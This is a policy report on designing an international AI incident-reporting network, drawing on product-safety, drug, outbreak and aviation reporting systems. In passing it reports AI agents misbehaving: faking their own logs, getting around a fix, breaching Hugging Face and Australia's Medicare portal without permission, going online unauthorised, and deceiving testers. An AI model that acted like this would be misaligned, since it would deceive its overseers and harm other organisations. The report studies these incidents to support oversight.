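A much simpler aid is a reference number that stays with the case. E2B has a field for the numbers a case received in earlier databases, and Barrett and colleagues used it to identify thousands of duplicates with help from the Spanish, Dutch and British authorities. The OECD's monitor has four entries on the Hugging Face breach. If the first public notice had carried a number and later ones had repeated it, software could have grouped them without comparing their wording.

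### What product alerts leave out

A Safety Gate alert has a more specific purpose than a drug report, because an inspector in another country has to use it to find the product on a shelf or a website. In *Combating Unsafe Products* (2021), Purves and Echikson graded 918 public alerts from January to August 2020 on whether they contained the details needed to do this. They excluded cars, food and information-only notices.

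Alerts were scored out of 100, with 20 points each for a product name and a brand, and 10 each for a model number, other details such as size or colour, a clear photograph, the risk, the action required and recall information. The average score was 72.8, but 98.5 per cent of the alerts lacked at least one item and only 14 were complete.

Amazon and Rakuten, which run online marketplaces, funded the study, and Echikson consulted for Rakuten. Both companies had promised the Commission to remove dangerous products listed on Safety Gate, so they had an interest in showing that the alerts made this difficult. But the alerts are public, so anyone can check the grades.

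The figure of 98.5 per cent counts minor omissions the same as serious ones. About one alert in five (207) scored 90, so it lacked only one ten-point item. Only 58 alerts had a working link to the manufacturer's page. A missing link makes it harder for consumers to get their money back, but it doesn't stop an inspector from finding the product. National authorities also receive a fuller file than the public does.

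The other gaps are more worrying. Of the alerts, 26 per cent gave no brand, and around a fifth gave no product name or no model number. Only 40 per cent gave further details such as colour, size or batch number. One alert for a necklace containing cadmium, a toxic metal, included a photograph with numbers on it but gave no brand or product name, so a reader could not tell whether the numbers were a barcode, a batch number or a model number.

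Some products are harder to identify than others. All 11 alerts on fireworks scored above 80, while more than half of the 41 on jewellery scored 50 or less. Purves and Echikson explain that fireworks are heavily regulated, whereas jewellery often comes from small companies with little packaging or labelling. Better forms could not have solved this, because inspectors can't record a model number that isn't on the product. AI systems are similarly hard to identify when they act without leaving any sign of which model they are.

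Authorities can send an incomplete alert and add to it later, but Purves and Echikson found that many alerts never seemed to be updated. The EU has since tightened its rules on what a notification must contain, so newer alerts may be more complete.

### What happens after a product alert

National authorities reported 5,794 follow-up actions through Safety Gate in 2025, a record and 35 per cent more than in 2024, according to the European Commission. They withdrew products from the market, stopped them at the border, told online marketplaces to remove listings or recalled products from buyers.

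This total doesn't show how many of the year's 4,671 alerts led to action abroad, because one alert can produce follow-up actions in many countries. If 200 alerts had each led to action in all 29 other countries, the total would have been 5,800. It would have been about the same if nearly every alert had led to action in one other country and some in a second. Some of the actions in 2025 may also have responded to alerts from earlier years.

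The total number of actions has risen, but the number per alert has fallen from about 2.4 in 2020, when authorities reported 5,377 actions and 2,253 alerts, to 1.2 in 2025. The newer alerts may concern products sold in fewer countries, so the fall does not prove that authorities have become less diligent. A better measure would be the share of countries where the product was on sale that acted, but each country would have to report when it had looked and found nothing.

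Online marketplaces have a clearer record. In 2019, the Commission reported that the companies that had signed its safety pledge removed, within two working days, 87 per cent of the listings that authorities flagged. A listing is easy to remove once identified, but sellers can put the product back on sale, and the Commission's web crawler still finds many such products online.

Getting a product back from people who have bought it is much harder. Alleweldt and colleagues describe the effectiveness of recalls as "relatively low". When they did their evaluation, the EU had no common rules on how to run a recall, how to tell consumers about it or what to offer them. The current regulation requires companies to offer a remedy, such as a refund.

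A Commission survey cited by Purves and Echikson found that only about half of consumers had come across any recall information. Of those who learned that something they had bought was recalled, 46.3 per cent returned the product and 35.1 per cent kept using it. If half of a product's owners heard about a recall and 35 per cent of those kept using the product, about two thirds of all owners would still be using it, even though the alert had reached their country and the authority had done its job.

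### Why countries act differently on the same drug

The drug network leaves each country to decide what to do, and countries often decide differently. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reports a search for every medicine that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn in at least one country because of side effects. The search found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

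Some of these differences are harmless. A company may never have sold the drug anywhere else, or a country with few alternatives may have decided that the benefits still outweighed the risk. Regulators can also add a warning or restrict who may take a drug instead of withdrawing it. In Spain, about a third of drug safety alerts led to restrictions on use, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, and regulators withdraw only about 5 to 7 per cent of the drugs named in alerts.

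But the pattern across continents suggests that some countries could not act on what others knew. African countries withdrew 63 of the drugs and European countries 309, although Africa has slightly more countries. Onakpoya and colleagues cite WHO figures showing that 39 per cent of African countries lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines. They assume that a drug withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across the whole continent, so their comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Still, a regulator with few staff may have nobody to assess the warnings it receives.

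Regulators have also been slow to act on warnings. The median time from the first published report of a side effect to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Over the decades, first reports have come sooner after a drug's launch, but drugs reported earlier were not withdrawn any faster once reported. An AI incident network could therefore deliver warnings much faster without governments responding much sooner.

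Individual reports still mattered a great deal. For 71 per cent of the withdrawn drugs, Onakpoya and colleagues found no evidence for withdrawal stronger than case reports and similar studies. The share was 35 per cent for drugs launched from 2000 onwards, but there were only 26 of these. When a regulator has only a handful of cases on which to base a withdrawal, a missing start date can matter much more than it does in a database of millions.

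### What an AI report should identify

If an AI agent confuses two medicines at a hospital in Singapore, a hospital in Kenya that uses the same model needs to know whether its own agent could make the same mistake. The model's name isn't enough to determine this, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its system instructions (the standing instructions an organisation gives a model before any user's request) and the software tools it can use.

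| Detail | Why another hospital needs it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | To check whether it uses the same model | The provider; the hospital may know only a product name |
| System instructions | An instruction to shorten drug names, for example, might have caused the confusion | The hospital or its software supplier |
| Tools and data sources | A drug database might have returned the wrong medicine | The hospital or its software supplier |
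| Logs of inputs, outputs and actions | To see where the mistake began | Often split between the provider and the hospital |

If the fault lies in the drug database, a Kenyan hospital that uses the same model with a different database may be safe, while a hospital that uses another company's model with the same database may be at risk. An alert that names only the model would warn the first hospital and miss the second.

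A provider can also change a hosted model, its safety filters or its settings without changing the name customers see. The exact time of the mistake is therefore almost as useful as the version number, because the provider can use it to look up what was running. This only works if the provider keeps a dated record of these changes, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

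Sidhu and colleagues compared the information requested by the European Commission's template, the OECD's common reporting framework and CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How people use it, how independently it works, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents on the system, model and data |
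| The cause | Two open questions at first; the root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse, overreliance and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
| The harm | Mainly to users | To a wider range of groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions | Includes how often it happens and whether anyone can remedy it |

The Commission's approach is closest to Safety Gate's. A serial number helps an inspector find a particular medical device, but is little help to another hospital trying to learn how an agent was set up. Answers to the OECD's questions would better explain the confused prescription, while CSET's documents would help an engineer who wanted to examine the model. A form that combined all three would be very thorough, but a busy pharmacist would probably never finish it.

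Sidhu and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for less at first. In their own template, the reporter has to give the model's name and version, say who or what was affected and how, and list suspected causes. The reporter can mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body gives the case a number, which the reporter uses to add details later. The first report doesn't have to describe the agent's independence and tools. That is sensible when the reporter is a member of the public, but a hospital elsewhere would need this information.

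The template's form for initial and follow-up reports also has no separate field for the countries where the system is available or for what other users should do. Both would matter to a foreign regulator, who has to decide whether the warning applies locally. Safety Gate's files include supply-chain information for this reason.

A date can mislead if the form doesn't define it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the Commission's template could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. OpenAI might reasonably have given the date of its first fix, but its agents soon got around that fix. A foreign regulator who read that the incident had ended would have had little reason to stay alert.

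People who report an incident may have no access to the logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A hospital's log may also contain patients' names and illnesses, and patients can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. The hospital could keep the full log, send a short extract and let investigators request the rest.

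Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storage that makes unauthorised changes detectable. This matters more for AI agents than for most products because an agent can fake its own logs, as an OpenAI agent did.

When an agent attacks an outside organisation, the victim may have excellent logs and still not know which model was involved, as happened to Hugging Face. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described ways to trace their systems' activity or output after release. Other developers may have ways to do this that they haven't published. Until tracing improves, a network will have to accept reports about unknown models and let recipients check them against their own records.

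### Fixing a hosted model and recalling an open one

What a country can do with an AI report depends a great deal on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can change it for all of them at once. A perfume maker cannot do that with bottles it has already sold. If the provider corrects the model that confused the two medicines, it can protect hospitals in Singapore, Kenya and everywhere else on the same day, without inspectors having to search shops or patients having to return anything.

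The most urgent message about a hosted model may therefore be the one to its provider. Other governments still need to be told, because a central fix doesn't undo what the model has already done. Hospitals in Kenya may have issued wrong prescriptions the week before the fix, and only they can find those patients. If regulators relied on the provider to repair the model quietly, nobody would tell the hospitals to look.

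The fix may also not reach some users, because a customer may have chosen to stay on an older version or may use the model through another company's cloud service that updates it later. If the hospital's own instructions caused the mistake, the provider may not be able to correct it. Sometimes the repair fails, as OpenAI's did, or causes new errors in other languages or tasks. A foreign regulator can ask local hospitals to test the new version, but without the provider's help it may not be able to tell what changed.

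A government that isn't satisfied with the repair can tell its own hospitals to stop using the model or order the provider to withdraw it from the country. If other governments accept the repair, the model may be available in one country and banned in its neighbour, a pattern Onakpoya and colleagues found for medicines.

An open-weight model is different because users can run their own copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove the faulty one, but neither can delete the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer usually doesn't know who has them, and some users will have modified the model and passed it on under another name. A government can ban use of the model, but no authority can recall every copy.

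Some companies run open-weight models on their servers and offer them to customers as a service. They can replace or withdraw a model for those customers, just as the provider of a hosted model can. An alert should reach these companies first, since each may serve thousands of users. Hospitals that run their own copies need a direct warning, though the consumer survey suggests that many would do nothing even if they received one.

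The warning has to contain more than the model's name. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, would let a hospital check whether it has an exact copy of the faulty version. It would not identify modified copies, because changing the files changes the code. The warning should also describe a temporary safeguard, such as requiring a pharmacist to confirm any medicine whose name resembles another medicine's.

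Open weights do have one advantage for the receiving country. Its experts can download the model and test it themselves, without asking the developer for access or worrying that the model will change during the test. If an alert included the prompts that produced the mistake, a hospital in Kenya could try them the same day on its own copy, whether or not it had modified the model.

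## Why states and companies hold back, and what protects those who share

A hospital in Kenya can learn from a mistake in Singapore only if someone in Singapore admits to it. The admission may bring a lawsuit, lost customers or a ban on exports, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) treats outbreak warnings as a global public good because every country gains from a warning, whether or not it helped to produce it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the warning to others.

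### The Omicron travel bans

South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the Covid-19 virus on 24 November 2021, according to *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant* (2021), a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron, and the United States announced that it would suspend entry from eight countries in southern Africa. By 28 November about 56 countries had introduced travel measures against the variant, according to WHO figures reported in the Shepparton News.

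South Africa's foreign ministry compared the travel bans on the country to a punishment for being good at genetic sequencing (*South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*, 2021). It added that other countries had found new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa, and that the reaction to those countries had been very different. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the system "disincentivises countries from alerting others", the South China Morning Post reported in *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre in pandemic politics*.

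The bans also made the variant harder to track. The Daily Maverick reported that South African scientists had warned they could run out of imported testing chemicals. Other African countries relied on flights to send samples to laboratories in countries like South Africa.

It is disputed whether the bans protected the countries that imposed them. In *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*, Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues (2025) looked at countries with good genetic monitoring and many travellers from the place where a variant was first found. Omicron had reached these countries a median of 10 days before their restrictions began, and the earlier Delta variant more than a month before.

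Canada may have done better. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions in reducing SARS-CoV-2 variant importations and burden* estimates that its travel restrictions against several variants prevented about 970,000 diagnosed cases and 561 deaths, mostly by stopping flights from India during the Delta wave. The estimate assumes that the infections kept out would have spread much like those that got in.

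Governments will keep wanting to use bans if bans sometimes work, and a country deciding whether to report an outbreak knows this. In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) argues that other states can't credibly promise to avoid excessive measures once an outbreak is public.

International law tries to offer countries a bargain in which they report disease early and others, in return, limit the measures that harm trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to conferences on cholera that began in 1851. Under Article 43 of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a travel or trade measure must not be more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives that would give enough protection. Governments must base the measure on scientific principles, the available evidence and any WHO advice, and review it within three months.

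If the WHO disagrees with a measure, it can only ask the government to reconsider. A country harmed by the measure can request talks, which the Director-General may help to arrange under the 2024 amendments. Article 43 doesn't provide for fines or compensation. *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022), a comment by global health lawyers, adds that the regulations don't prohibit travel bans in all circumstances, so a government can defend one as a precaution. The United States lifted its Omicron travel ban on 31 December 2021, before a three-month review would have been due.

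### Concealment or slow detection

South Africa reported the variant despite the risk, so the episode shows that a warning can harm the country that gives it, but not how often the prospect of harm keeps countries silent. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) examines how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and finds evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, causes delay. Talwar and colleagues, summarising what appears to be the same study, say that countries reported later if they had more to lose from trade or travel barriers or faced stronger political opposition at home, even after allowing for their capacity to detect outbreaks.

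This evidence is indirect because nobody records when a government decides to withhold information. Measures of a country's laboratories and clinics are also imperfect, so some of the delay that looks like unwillingness to report could be due to weak surveillance not captured by those measures.

Meningitis in Africa offers a better test, because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports to the WHO from 54 countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries with meningitis, so a country that reported cases could make the journey harder for its own citizens. After another large outbreak in 1996, an international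 group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a set level.

Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by 5.0 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend, or nearly three countries a year. Once countries that reported meningitis could get vaccine, the share rose by 6.2 points a year. Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles, which neither policy covered, as a comparison. Relative to measles, the fall was 3.4 points a year and could be due to chance, but the rise was 6.6 points a year and statistically significant.

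The fall in reports was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. The Saudi government would hardly have believed a country in the belt that suddenly reported no cases, but a country that usually had a few cases could plausibly claim to have none. Worse laboratories would not easily explain this pattern. A standard method for reporting meningitis, which the WHO introduced at about the same time as the vaccine scheme, could explain part of the later rise in reports. Even so, the evidence that offering help encourages countries to report is stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rules discouraged them.

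Officials can also suppress a report before the national government hears of it. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists who worked in 19 countries and territories. Half said that staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, 43 per cent said the same of fear of punishment or blame, 39 per cent of pressure not to report, and 36 per cent of fear of economic damage.

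One survey respondent had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town that didn't want to declare it. Another described provincial officials blocking a hospital's report of an unusual disease because it would cause trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. The survey covers only people who received it through their training programmes and chose to answer, so the percentages may not hold for the whole region.

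Unwillingness to report can also slow detection. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that a country with little reason to report won't run an effective surveillance system. Some of the weeks that Kluberg and colleagues counted as discovery delay may therefore have been lost because a government preferred not to look. Better laboratories would still help, since half of the epidemiologists named the lack of staff, but they would not be enough.

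How much a country risks by reporting an AI incident depends on who built the model. If Singapore reports a fault in an American model, the American company loses customers, and Singapore has much less to fear than South Africa did when it reported the Omicron variant. If the United States reports the same fault, other governments may restrict one of its most valuable exports. The countries most willing to report may therefore be those that only use the models and know least about what went wrong.

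### How a report becomes evidence

Companies fear lawsuits more than travel bans. In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, so a company that wrote nothing down has less to hand over. Suppose an AI agent confuses two medicines and a patient is injured. If the provider's engineers had written a frank account of the same mistake three months earlier, the patient's lawyer could use it to argue that the agent caused the injury and that the provider knew of the danger.

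McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, says companies haven't contributed to a shared record because those best able to understand a failure are the most reluctant to document it. He thinks their legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits are pending, and people are bringing more product liability cases against OpenAI.

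McGregor bases this explanation on eight years of running the database and advising companies and governments, not on a count of the reports that lawyers stopped. In surveys of clinicians, fear of a lawsuit was a much less common reason for not reporting than not knowing what to report. Liability probably matters more at companies, though, because their lawyers are more likely to see an incident report before it is shared. Staying silent also carries legal risk, because a jury may be harsher on a company that knew of a danger and hid it.

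Companies keep related records, such as user complaints and bug reports, without calling them incidents. McGregor suggests that company lawyers turn what they learn from incidents into requirements for engineers, in a form that doesn't add to the company's liability. That could make the company's next model safer, but a hospital using a competitor's model would learn nothing from it.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. A product's system instructions and tools can help another hospital judge whether it has the same problem, but they could also help a competitor copy the product. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect such information. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. Without one, regulators in Brussels could still warn regulators in Nairobi that the system confused medicines,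 but they might have to leave out the instructions that caused the error.

Some incident details are dangerous to publish. A hospital can safely publish a prompt that made an agent mix up two drug names, but attackers could reuse one that makes an agent break into a server. The provider of a hosted model can fix the model before publishing the prompt. For an open-weight model, there may never be a safe time to publish, because people will keep running the old copies.

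### The promise to pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard the warning.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, still the best-known example of a safe harbour. The FAA, which regulates American aviation, announced a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union told the FAA that the agency "cannot be the recipient of the information", according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA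 collects and analyses the reports, according to NASA's history of the programme.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too far, but no collision follows. The pilot reports this to NASA, whose staff study the report and remove the names. The aviation regulator, the FAA, has a policy of not asking for such reports to use in enforcement, and NASA will not release them for that purpose. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot meets the policy's conditions.

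According to NASA, a pilot who reports a mistake is protected only if the mistake was unintentional and doesn't show that the pilot is unqualified, the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years, and the report was sent within 10 days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. The 10-day limit gives pilots a reason to report quickly, because they can't be sure that nobody else noticed the mistake.

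By March 2012 the system had received a million reports and was receiving more than 60,000 a year, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. The system's director said that NASA had never broken a reporter's confidence. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

These figures show that many people in aviation trust the system, but not how many mistakes still go unreported. They also can't show how many reports people would have filed without the immunity, because there was no similar group of pilots without it to compare. The union's refusal to report to the FAA is some evidence that the separation mattered.

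A direct copy would do less for AI companies, because the original protects individuals from a regulator's penalties but does not protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits. If California promised not to fine OpenAI over an incident it had reported, an injured person's lawyer could still ask a court for the report. A California law would not bind a German court, so sending the report abroad could expose the company to new claims. Governments in a network would need to agree on how their courts and agencies may use the reports they receive.

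The aviation model fits employees better. An engineer who saw agents going online without permission could report it to a body with no power over the company. But removing the engineer's name might not hide who had reported it, because perhaps only ten people were watching the test, while the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots.

### Keeping blame out of the investigation

Another remedy is to let investigators find the cause of an incident while courts and regulators decide separately who should pay. Under international aviation rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages. Families can still sue using other evidence, such as maintenance records.

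Legislators could protect AI incident reports in a similar way, so that a patient's lawyer could not use the company's report in court but could still obtain the logs, emails and test results. In principle the patient would lose nothing, because without the protection the company might never have written the report. The company would still take some risk, since a lawyer who hears about an incident knows which logs to ask for. Nobody has tried this widely enough with AI to know whether companies would report more.

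### Giving different readers different details

The older networks also encourage sharing by controlling who can see which information. The WHO, for example, has a secure site for National Focal Points, and Safety Gate restricts access to parts of its files.

Medical-device regulators share reports more selectively. Through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, they exchange confidential reports on serious problems with devices sold in several countries. Only regulators that accept the confidentiality rules can take part, so a manufacturer's secrets don't automatically reach every country that might want to know about the problem.

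In the case of the confused medicines, an AI network could likewise share different details with different groups. The public would learn which product was affected and what precautions to take, and regulators would also receive the system instructions and logs. If attackers could exploit the fault, only the provider and a few security teams would need the exact prompts.

There is little direct evidence that restricted access increases reporting. Countries that report outbreaks on the WHO's secure site might have reported them on a public one too. Restricted access also offers less protection as more people gain access, because a document that officials in more than 190 countries can read may not stay secret for long.

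### Making silence less useful

A government or company gains little by hiding something that others will reveal anyway. The WHO has the power to ask governments about unofficial reports partly for this reason. This may also explain why countries in the meningitis belt kept reporting when countries outside it stopped.

*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?* compares the timing of WHO reports with that of reports on ProMED-mail, an email service that circulates outbreak news from many sources. The gap in timing was associated with a country's civil liberties and level of development. The paper notes that it may overstate the effect of openness because it could not account for differences in communications.

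Countries can also face restrictions because of rumours, even if they have said nothing. Laxminarayan and Malani examine these "preemptive sanctions", which other countries impose because they fear an unconfirmed outbreak. If neighbours are likely to close their borders anyway, a government gains less by keeping quiet. Something similar may have happened to AI developers in July 2026, when OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face drew suspicion to its competitors and Anthropic checked its own tests.

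Outside sources work best for incidents that leave traces on someone else's computers. A newspaper could ask Google about its model's hacks because the model had reached other companies' computers. Nobody outside can see a model deceive its testers in a closed laboratory. To learn of such cases, a network has to rely on employees, legal duties and the company's own reasons to report.

It could also give them better reasons to report. The meningitis vaccine scheme worked because a country that reported an outbreak got something it needed. A hospital that reports a fault could get the provider's help in finding affected patients, and a small country could get technical staff to investigate. The Asia-Pacific epidemiologists seem to favour help over threats. Training had a high impact on reporting according to 71 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent for rewards and 20 per cent for punishing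 people who fail to report.

### What secrecy costs the public

The main objection to this confidentiality is that it protects companies from the people they may have harmed. Patients can't avoid a faulty AI agent if only regulators know about it, and researchers can't check whether the regulators did their job. California's confidential reports already cause this problem, since even the legislator who chairs the responsible committee could not tell whether companies were complying. A company might also report an incident mainly to gain the protection reporting provides.

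Supporters of confidentiality reply that an honest private report is better than none. The aviation system's record supports them, and the system limits the harm from secrecy in two ways. It excludes accidents and crimes, so nobody can use it to hide a crash, and the FAA notes that NASA regularly publishes findings from the reports. An AI regulator would find anonymous publication harder. If it announced that an unnamed developer's agents had attacked a platform for AI models, most readers would guess which developer it was, because there would be only five or six candidates.

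The reply is convincing for near misses that companies could otherwise keep to themselves. It is much weaker for serious harm that the law already requires them to report, because they would have to report it even if the reports were public. A regulator could reasonably keep an engineer's name secret permanently, and an attack method secret until most users have installed a fix. It would have far less reason to hide that an incident happened, which product was involved or what patients should do.

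### When the information is also a weapon

Rivalry between governments adds a reason for secrecy that no safe harbour can remove. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was not an AI incident, since no system had harmed or nearly harmed anyone. But the companies had to decide whom to tell and how much, just as someone reporting an incident does.

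They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their statement mentions no other government.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, a very common encryption method. Unlike the later findings, those attacks did not affect any system in use. A detailed account of the later findings could have shown others how to exploit them.

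Other countries can still act on the warning. The companies say that the US government's newer "post-quantum" encryption standards do not share the weaknesses, and anyone can adopt those standards without knowing how the attack works. But the statement does not name the affected algorithms, so a government that can't afford to replace all its systems at once doesn't know which to replace first. It also can't check the assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

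The partial disclosure also caused confusion. According to The Rupture Brief (2026), three US agencies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

A weakness in encryption is more useful to a government while others don't know about it, because intelligence agencies can use it to read foreign messages. The companies' statement does not suggest that the United States has done this, but any government that learned of such a weakness first would be tempted to. Incident reports can have similar value. A rival would learn from an account of how an unreleased model escaped from a test what the model can do and where its developer's defences failed. The United States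 might share that account with Britain but tell China only enough to prevent a misunderstanding.

Health information is usually less sensitive, though governments bargain over it too. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that Indonesia demanded access to vaccines in return for sharing H5N1 bird flu samples. Many AI incident reports should be easier to share than either kind of information. An intelligence agency would gain little from learning that an AI agent confuses two medicines, so governments could exchange such reports widely while sharing attack methods with only a few allies.

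Secrecy also protects for only a limited time. The companies themselves warn that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If an adversary makes one, countries that don't know which algorithms are weak may still be relying on them.

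## What an AI incident network would need

Each of the older networks has parts that would suit AI, but governments could not copy any of them whole. Safety Gate issues alerts only after an authority has acted, the drug programme can take months, and the outbreak rules let a receiving country ignore a warning. A workable AI network would need about nine parts.

| Part | Main evidence | Strength | View it favours |
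|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points reachable at any hour | Australian officials missed OpenAI's email for a day and a half | Moderate: the need is clear, but nobody has compared countries with and without one | All four |
| A short list of events always shared | Officials agreed on clear-cut outbreaks and split on borderline ones | Moderate for outbreaks, weak for AI | Binding duties |
| A brief first notice, then a fuller report | OpenAI told Australia nothing until it had finished investigating | Weak: a few cases | Binding duties |
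| A common format | Analysts can pool drug reports from more than 160 countries | Strong for pooling; a format doesn't make reports complete | Voluntary exchange |
| A secretariat that can check unofficial reports | The WHO asked China about SARS after hearing of it elsewhere | Moderate, but indirect | Open monitoring, backed by a duty to reply |
| Confidential and public tiers | American pilots send tens of thousands of confidential reports a year | Weak: no comparison with an open system | Confidential channels |
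| Analysts who look for patterns | Pooled drug reports reveal many real side effects | Strong for medicines, weak for AI | Voluntary exchange, open monitoring |
| Recorded follow-up | Safety Gate countries recorded 5,794 actions in 2025 | Weak: many might have happened anyway | Binding duties |
| Help for countries with little capacity | More African countries reported meningitis once reporting brought vaccine | Moderate | Voluntary exchange |

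The case for contact points rests largely on the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, because the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's agent got into the portal on 19 June, and the company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

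The delay lasted 92 days in total, with up to 54 before discovery, at least 29 inside OpenAI and nine inside the Australian government. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A published list of duty officers would have cost very little and could have saved most of the nine days inside the government, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before that.

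A list of contact points also goes out of date. Participants in The Future Society's London session said that many organisations have untested response plans, and that confusion about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis. The secretariat should therefore phone every contact point without warning a few times a year. Large AI developers and cloud companies would need contact points too.

Four kinds of event could go on the list of incidents that countries always share: theft of a model's weights; substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a developer's loss of control over a model; and an AI agent entering or damaging another organisation's systems in another country without permission. The first three come from Gomez and colleagues. The fourth is needed because a customer's agent can do damage abroad even when the developer's controls are working normally.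 The intrusions that came to light in 2026 would have produced a few dozen notices at most. National regulators would screen all other incidents before sharing any of them.

The first notice should be due 24 hours after someone reasonably suspects such an event, even if nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. The common format doesn't have to be uniform in every respect. Sidhu and colleagues point out that countries have to reconcile their definitions of an incident, because these determine who must report, but can use several systems for classifying causes and harms. The Future Society also suggests adding AI codes to forms that people already fill in. For example, an extra box on a hospital's medication-error form might record a confused prescription that a pharmacist would never report as an "AI incident".

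The secretariat would have powers like the WHO's. It could question a government about unofficial reports, with a first reply due within 24 hours, and warn other members if the government refused to cooperate. Governments seem furthest from agreeing on this part. The signatories of the Paris call committed to early warning systems, but they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when it came to a new body, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

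For sensitive material, The Future Society recommends an intermediary like the information-sharing centres that companies use in cybersecurity. It would collect reports from companies and governments and pass them on without names. The 2025 US AI Action Plan recommended something similar, so even the US government might support this part.

Finding patterns in incident reports needs a slower channel than responding to emergencies does. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. This shows that one international body can keep different kinds of report apart. An AI network could have an urgent channel with replies within hours, and a second channel where analysts review less serious faults every week.

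Each country that received an alert would record one of four answers: the system isn't in use here, it is in use without problems, we found the problem and acted, or we haven't checked. The last answer would be the most useful to the secretariat, because it would show which countries needed help. Singapore's digital minister warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) that countries may come to depend on systems they can't fully inspect, and may see little of how those systems work when something goes wrong. A shared technical team could be on call for these countries. The countries would also have a reason to report incidents if doing so brought the team's help within a day.

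### An agent from country A, a firm in B and a port in C

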